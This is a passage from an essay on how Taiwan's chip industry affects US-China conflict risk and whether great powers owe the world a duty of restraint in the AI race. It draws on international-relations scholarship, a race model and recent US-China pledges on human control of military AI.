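The views disagree most clearly about which country ought to need Taiwan's chips.

| Who needs the chips | Commercial peace | Coercion view | Trade expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Safest, since both would lose | Each fears the other's hold on the island | Safe while both expect supplies to continue |
| China only | China holds back | America applies pressure and China tries to escape it | Dangerous if China expects a cut-off |
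| America only | Chips give China no reason to hold back | China threatens America's supply | America may act if it fears a cut-off |
| Neither | Chips restrain nobody | Least to fight over | Other trade matters more |

Supporters of the fourth view, that trade spreads dangerous technology, are concerned with the race. They would like only America to have the chips, because this would give it the largest lead. Thompson, as well as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, think this situation is the most likely to lead to an attack on Taiwan.

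A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that attacking Taiwan harms China by 10 units if China needs the chips, and by another 10 if America needs them, because America is then more likely to fight. But depriving America of chips also helps China in the AI race. Suppose this benefit is 5 if China's leaders are relaxed about the race and 15 if they are afraid of losing it. The table shows the chips' net effect on China's incentive to attack, leaving out politics and all other factors.

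| Who needs the chips | China relaxed about AI | China afraid of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −15 | −5 |
| China only | −10 | −10 |
| America only | −5 | +5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If only America now needs the most advanced chips, Thompson's proposal would move the two countries from the third row to the first. China's reasons to attack would fall by 10 whatever its leaders thought about AI. Building enough factories in America would move them from the third row to the fourth, which helps only if China fears losing the race. If it doesn't, building them removes a reason for restraint, as Pham and Scholten warn.

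All this assumes that Beijing believes American dependence on the chips makes America more likely to fight. If Beijing doesn't believe this, the figures in the first and third rows rise by 10, and the chips would give a frightened China a reason to attack even when both countries need them. The chips are therefore least reliable as a deterrent if Beijing fears losing the AI race and doubts that America would fight.

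### Factories outside Taiwan

TSMC opened an advanced factory in Arizona in late 2024 and was making chips for Nvidia there by 2025. It has promised to spend more than $100 billion on further plants, packaging and research in the United States. But in January 2026 Stratechery noted that chips made in Arizona still went to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

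Trump administration officials have demanded that 40% of chip manufacturing move to the United States by 2028, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. That target looks out of reach. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new factory takes two to three years to build, and that most of the extra capacity from the company's 2026 spending of $52–56 billion will arrive in 2028 and 2029.

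China is also still far from independent in chipmaking. Its 2015 industrial plan called for Chinese firms to make 40% of the chips used in the country by 2020, but they made only 5.9%. SMIC has grown since then, and China has built large capacity for older kinds of chip, but the country still relies on Western machines to make its best chips.

Pham and Scholten oppose only trying to bring the whole supply chain home. They accept the Arizona factory, which gives America a reserve supply while leaving it dependent on foreign suppliers. Their distinction matters for AI because an American factory that could package its own chips would remove much of China's reason to attack Taiwan's factories, even if all its machines were foreign.

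Spreading production would probably also speed up the AI race. TSMC cut its capital spending in 2023 and 2024, just as demand for AI chips took off, and Wei told investors in January 2026 that chips from TSMC were the bottleneck for new data centres. Thompson calls this the "TSMC brake" and wants big technology companies to support Samsung and Intel as rivals, so that all three build more factories. This would make the world less dependent on Taiwan and an attack on it less tempting, but it would give developers more computing power sooner, which could leave less time to make advanced AI safe.

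## Whether great powers have a special duty of restraint

Many proposals for avoiding an AI catastrophe would have a government give up an advantage, for example by slowing its own companies or not cutting off a rival's supplies. A government that does this because it expects its own people to be safer is being prudent. It has a duty of restraint if it owes restraint to others even when its own people would be better off without it.

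Suppose a safety measure would harm the United States as much as losing 100,000 American lives, and would lower the chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone by one in 10,000. On average, it would save 35,000 of about 350 million Americans, so a government that counts only American lives would reject it. Worldwide, it would save 830,000 of 8.3 billion people. A Chinese government that faced the same tradeoff and counted only its own 1.4 billion citizens would accept the measure, because it would save 140,000 of them. If the measure lowered the risk by one in 1,000, it would save 350,000 Americans, and self-interest would be reason enough for the United States to adopt it. A duty of restraint therefore makes the most difference when a nation could reasonably accept a risk for its own citizens that is too high for the world as a whole.

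### Bull's great powers

The best-known account of what great powers owe comes from Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Bull belonged to the English School, whose scholars think that states form a society with shared rules even though no government stands above them. As Morris explains in *From ‘Peace by Dictation’ to International Organisation*, Bull defined great powers as states that are comparable in status, are in the front rank of military strength, and are recognised by both their own people and other states as having "certain special rights and duties". Bull concluded that Nazi Germany was not properly a great power because, despite its military strength, nobody thought it had these duties.

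The special rights include a permanent seat and a veto on the United Nations Security Council. Morris describes how Franklin Roosevelt first wanted the victors of the Second World War to keep order by "dictation", without an international organisation. American, British and Soviet planners gradually accepted that their countries would also need smaller states to recognise their leadership, and they designed the UN partly to win that recognition.

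In return, great powers are supposed to manage their relations with one another and use their influence to keep order among other states. Bull, as quoted in Loke's *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility*, said he was describing roles that great powers "can, and sometimes do, play". He did not claim that they usually play them, so a list of their misdeeds doesn't refute him.

Realists can accept much of this without believing in duties. Waltz also wrote that the most capable states take on special responsibilities, but he meant that they look after a system in which they have a large stake. According to Hoffmann's *Hedley Bull and his contribution to international relations* (1986), Bull denied that states' moral beliefs could be reduced to their interests, and gave the rule that agreements must be kept as an example. Bull also thought governments were often foolish or mistaken.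 If he was right about that, a sense of duty can be useful even when prudence also recommends restraint, because it may still restrain a government that has misjudged its interests.

### Where a special duty could come from

At a press conference in Beijing in 2009, Barack Obama welcomed a role for China in which "a growing economy is joined by growing responsibilities". Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012) start from this event in the *Introduction* to *Special Responsibilities*. They doubt that duties simply grow with wealth, and they compare three problems in which states have divided these duties differently.

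Stephen Walt (2013), in a review of *Special Responsibilities*, summarises the book's comparison of nuclear weapons, climate change and finance. A treaty gives some states different nuclear obligations from others. Rich countries caused most of climate change but cannot solve it without China and India, and governments still argue over who should do what. The United States once anchored the financial system, but so much now runs through markets and private firms that it is unclear whether anyone is responsible. AI is like nuclear weapons in how much harm it could do, but its development is organised more like finance.

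Gaskarth (2017), in *Rising Powers, Responsibility, and International Society*, distinguishes obligations that come from capacity, contribution and status. A fourth ground for obligation, from the ethics of risk, is that it can be wrong to expose people to danger without their consent.

A country's capacity to help can give it a duty to do so, which is why rich countries owe help after a tsunami they did nothing to cause. This reasoning applies strongly to the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power and could slow the most advanced work by regulating a handful of companies. China could slow its own developers, but the most advanced work would continue elsewhere. Capacity also depends on knowledge. No government knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so capacity better supports a duty to slow down or pay for research than a duty to solve the problem.

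The argument from contribution is that a state that helped create a danger has a special duty to limit it. American companies have done most to build advanced AI, while Chinese ones have copied much of it and published powerful models that anyone can alter. Climate change is an imperfect comparison, because past emissions have already done damage that someone could be asked to repair. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so the duty would be to prevent one, much as someone who digs a pit beside a public path ought to fence it before anybody falls in.

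The argument from imposed risk seems to me the most persuasive when applied to AI. About 96% of the world's people are not American and 83% are not Chinese, so most of the people either country's developers endanger have no vote over what those developers do. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that people have a right not to be exposed to such risks unless the exposure is part of a fair arrangement that also benefits them. Even if AI brings everyone new medicines and cheaper goods, as developers can argue, a farmer in Indonesia runs the same risk of extinction as a programmer in California and will probably get a much smaller share of the gains.

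The argument closest to Bull's is that great powers owe restraint because they hold a privileged role. The UN Charter gives the Security Council "primary responsibility" for international peace, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. This gives both a clear reason to avoid war with each other. It is a weaker reason for restraint in a peaceful race to build AI, where no state has a recognised role. But the United States claims a right to decide which foreign companies may use advanced chips. By Bull's reasoning, other states could ask what it will do for them in return.

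Only the last of these grounds is confined to great powers. A small state that built a dangerous AI would impose the same risk on everyone else and would owe them the same care. The United States and China owe more at present because they are the ones building it. *Special Responsibilities* also looks beyond great powers. As Walt reports, it would assign duties to whichever states or other actors can do most for the people who are most vulnerable and cannot protect themselves. The book's chapter defending this view, *The ethics of special responsibilities* (2012), describes it as initial and tentative.

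### Does the title excuse privilege?

Powerful states have often used talk of responsibility to get their way. Walt notes that they invoke it to exempt themselves from rules they expect weaker states to follow. *Emerging Powers and the Notion of International Responsibility* argues that established powers have kept changing what counts as responsible to keep countries such as Brazil out of the most important decisions. Bull himself lost patience with the superpowers and in 1980 published an essay called "The Great Irresponsibles?". Gaskarth cites Ken Booth's harsher view that great powers are gangsters running a global protection racket.

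These critics are right about much of the history. But calling a government irresponsible assumes it has responsibilities, so their complaint is an objection to how great powers behave, not to the duty itself. The complaint is also strongest against duties that come with a privileged role. If the United States owes the world caution because it is endangering the world, that duty gives it no extra rights.

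A harder problem is that governments disagree about what responsible conduct is. Gaskarth studied what Brazil, China and India said in the Security Council from 2011 to 2016, and found that China treated responsibility as incompatible with using force. He thinks this is incoherent, because a society of states needs some way to deal with members who break its rules. The same disagreement would arise over MAIM, the proposal that states sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. An American president might believe he had a duty to humanity to attack a reckless Chinese project, while the Chinese government would consider the attack irresponsible.

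### Citizens first

Walt objects that leaders are rewarded for looking after their own citizens and that few great powers act on any wider duty. This describes how governments behave, but they could be behaving badly. The moral version of the objection is that a government represents its citizens much as a lawyer represents a client, and should not sacrifice them for foreigners.

Governments may give their own citizens priority without ignoring everyone else. In the example above, suppose the American government counts a foreigner's life as a tenth of an American's. The measure is then worth 35,000 American lives plus a tenth of the other 795,000, or about 114,500. This still exceeds its cost of 100,000. Most people also think we may favour our families when giving help but not when creating danger. For example, a father may spend his money on his own children instead of his neighbour's,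 but he may not store explosives against the neighbour's wall to save on rent.

### Restraint when the rival shows none

A government that holds back alone may let a less careful rival win. Thomas Hobbes made a general form of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that moral rules always oblige us to want them kept, but do not oblige anyone to follow them when no one else does and so become prey to others.

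In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader can make disaster less likely by insisting on full safety, even though it then loses the race. This is because the trailing team was cutting corners only to keep up. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster was 50%. If the leader insists on full safety, the trailing team can win with any safety level below 0.6 and has no reason to go much lower, so the chance of disaster falls to about 40%. In a closer race, with a gap of 0.1, it falls from 87.5% to about 10%.

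This assumes that there are only two teams and that both fear disaster equally. If another American company is close behind, it will keep up the pressure on China. If Chinese leaders don't take the danger seriously, they may cut corners even without a rival. People who raise this objection usually have that second case in mind. Even so, the example separates two worries that are easy to confuse, since a country that holds back alone can lose the race without making a catastrophe more likely.

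Few governments would accept a duty of restraint that meant losing to a rival, and Hobbes would not require it of them. A more modest duty would cover precautions that give a rival little or no advantage, such as keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike. It would also require a government to make serious offers of joint limits and to keep any agreement as long as the rival does. Having some way to check whether the rival is complying helps make this duty reasonable.

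### Companies and smaller states

*Special responsibilities in world politics* (2012), another chapter of the same book, criticises earlier scholars for treating these duties as belonging only to great powers. The criticism is fair in the case of AI. The Netherlands is not a great power, but it can decide who gets the machines that print the most advanced chips. Private companies choose how carefully to test their models, and they know more about the danger than their governments do.

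Companies' duties do not cancel those of the state that hosts them. In the Trail Smelter case, Canada had to compensate the United States because fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia had damaged land across the border. An international tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to do serious harm of this kind to another. That harm was visible and proven, while the danger from AI is uncertain. Even so, the case makes it hard for Washington or Beijing to say that a disaster would be only a company's fault.

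Smaller states have also helped to define what great powers owe. Ireland began the campaign at the UN that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where American hydrogen-bomb tests had spread fallout, sued the nuclear powers at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only three of the cases went ahead, and in 2016 the court dismissed them without deciding whether those states had kept their obligations. Small states can spell out the duty and embarrass those who neglect it, but they have rarely been able to enforce it.

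### Wars that start elsewhere

Focusing on great powers could also lead people to overlook other dangers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside the great powers really add much less to the risk of catastrophe than a war between great powers. They look for ways such conflicts could draw great powers into war, help terrorists kill on a huge scale, or lead people to lose control of AI.

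Kempkey and colleagues think the first two effects are likely. There were 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Fighters also learn skills in war zones that they could not get from a manual. In Mexico, drone attacks by drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more, though the attacks were rising before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues are much less sure about loss of control. A desperate army might deploy an AI it had barely tested, but only if it could get one capable enough to be dangerous.

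They don't estimate the risk from great-power war, so their evidence doesn't establish how the two kinds of conflict compare. They also judge only whether a risk would rise, not by how much. But one of their models helps in thinking about duties. It multiplies the rate of smaller conflicts by the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, the share of those that build pressure to escalate, and the chance that attempts to calm things down fail.

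Suppose there are 60 such conflicts a year, great powers back opposite sides in 5% of them, and 10% of those threaten to escalate. If diplomacy succeeds 98% of the time, the yearly risk of a great-power war is about 0.6%. If faster weapons leave less time to talk and the success rate drops to 94%, the risk triples to 1.8%. These numbers are invented, but great powers do largely control every factor in this calculation except the number of conflicts, because they decide whether to take sides and when to stop.

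The paper therefore widens the great powers' duty of restraint more than it shifts that duty to others. *Contemporary Great Power Relations* already lists settling other countries' crises early among the great powers' traditional tasks. Terrorism is different because the attackers answer to nobody. Patricia Kim argues in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* that Washington and Beijing both have too much at stake to risk uncontrolled escalation, while terrorists and rogue states may not. The two governments would contribute mainly by keeping the most dangerous AI away from them, which means restricting what their own companies sell and publish.

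### What great powers have promised

Great powers have accepted some of these duties in public, in forms that vary a great deal in strength.

| Pledge | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article VI (1968) | Negotiating an end to the nuclear arms race, and disarmament | Treaty |
| US-Soviet agreement (1973) | Avoiding nuclear war, and consulting when it threatens | Signed agreement |
| Five-power statement (January 2022) | Never fighting a nuclear war | Published joint text, not legally binding |
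| Biden and Xi (November 2024) | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Published wording, not legally binding |
| Trump and Xi (September 2026) | A channel for AI safety | White House announcement |
| Trump and Xi (November 2026) | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | An American official's report |

The NPT comes closest to Bull's bargain. It recognises the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers and forbids other members from acquiring one. Under Article VI every member undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and disarmament, but only the nuclear powers have arsenals to give up. The United States and Russia have since scrapped most of their warheads. Walt doubts the treaty was the reason, because they also wanted to save money and stabilise their relations, and both still spend heavily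 on new weapons.

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in June 1973. They promised not to threaten or use force against each other or anyone else where this might endanger peace, and to consult urgently if nuclear war seemed possible. They did talk throughout the Middle East crisis four months later, as promised, but both also made threats.

In January 2022 China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They described avoiding war between nuclear powers as a duty, calling it one of their "foremost responsibilities". Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and its president put nuclear forces on special alert. Russia didn't break the statement's words, since it has not fought a nuclear war, but it used the fear of one to warn others not to interfere.

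The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no joint result. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Brookings collection, R. David Edelman recalls that defence officials on each side had been close to certain that the other was putting AI in or near the nuclear launch process. He credits the agreement to years of unofficial meetings between experts, followed by quiet diplomacy. Kim describes it as a pledge to exclude AI from nuclear command and control, but the wording is narrower and would still allow an AI to warn of an attack or recommend a response, as long as a person decided.

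Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to build what Washington called a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" (Cao, 2026, *‘Looming dangers’ under China-US ties*). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House said both leaders would now call AI "super intelligence".

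When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

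If Bessent's account is accurate, the 2026 agreement goes much further than the 2024 one because it covers all military decisions that use AI. But "involved" is so vague that it could describe an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a computer's list. Unless the two governments publish an agreed text, nobody can show that their leaders meant the same thing, and a later president could deny that there was ever a promise. Written pledges have failed too, but other governments can at least hold a great power to the wording.

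Neither government has yet promised the other to limit how fast it builds AI or how capable that AI may become. The nuclear pledges and the one on military decisions are about war. The safety channel might give early warning of a problem or help after one has occurred.

### What they owe to countries that depend on them

Economic interdependence gives great powers more ways to hurt countries that have no part in their disputes. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, just after the United States extended its export blacklist to firms like it. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and Honda had to stop production at a factory in Mexico for lack of cheap chips. A war over Taiwan would do the same kind of harm on a far larger scale.

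Economic interdependence strengthens the argument that great powers owe others restraint because they impose risks on them, and it adds an argument about reliance. A state that encourages others to depend on its goods gives them a reason not to look for other suppliers, so it owes them fair warning before it cuts them off. Similarly, the only ferry company serving an island should not stop service without notice. The duty is limited because the buyers also chose the cheaper supplier and profited from it.

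Interdependence can also make duties conflict. The American chip rules of November 2026 also restrict sales to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. If the rules make a catastrophe less likely, Malaysians and Brazilians benefit too, and Washington can justify the burden on them, which it could not do if it wanted only to win a tariff dispute or protect American sales. A great power that claims to restrict chips for the world's safety should therefore be willing to explain the danger, keep the restrictions narrow, and accept limits on its own developers.

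Smaller states could insist on this. An opinion article for CNA (2026) argues that the open world economy now depends on those with the most incentive to sustain it, rather than those with the most power to do so. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have a strong incentive, and American chip controls work well only if they cooperate. In exchange, they could ask Washington for binding safety rules on American AI companies. However, all four would be bargaining with the country they rely on for their defence.
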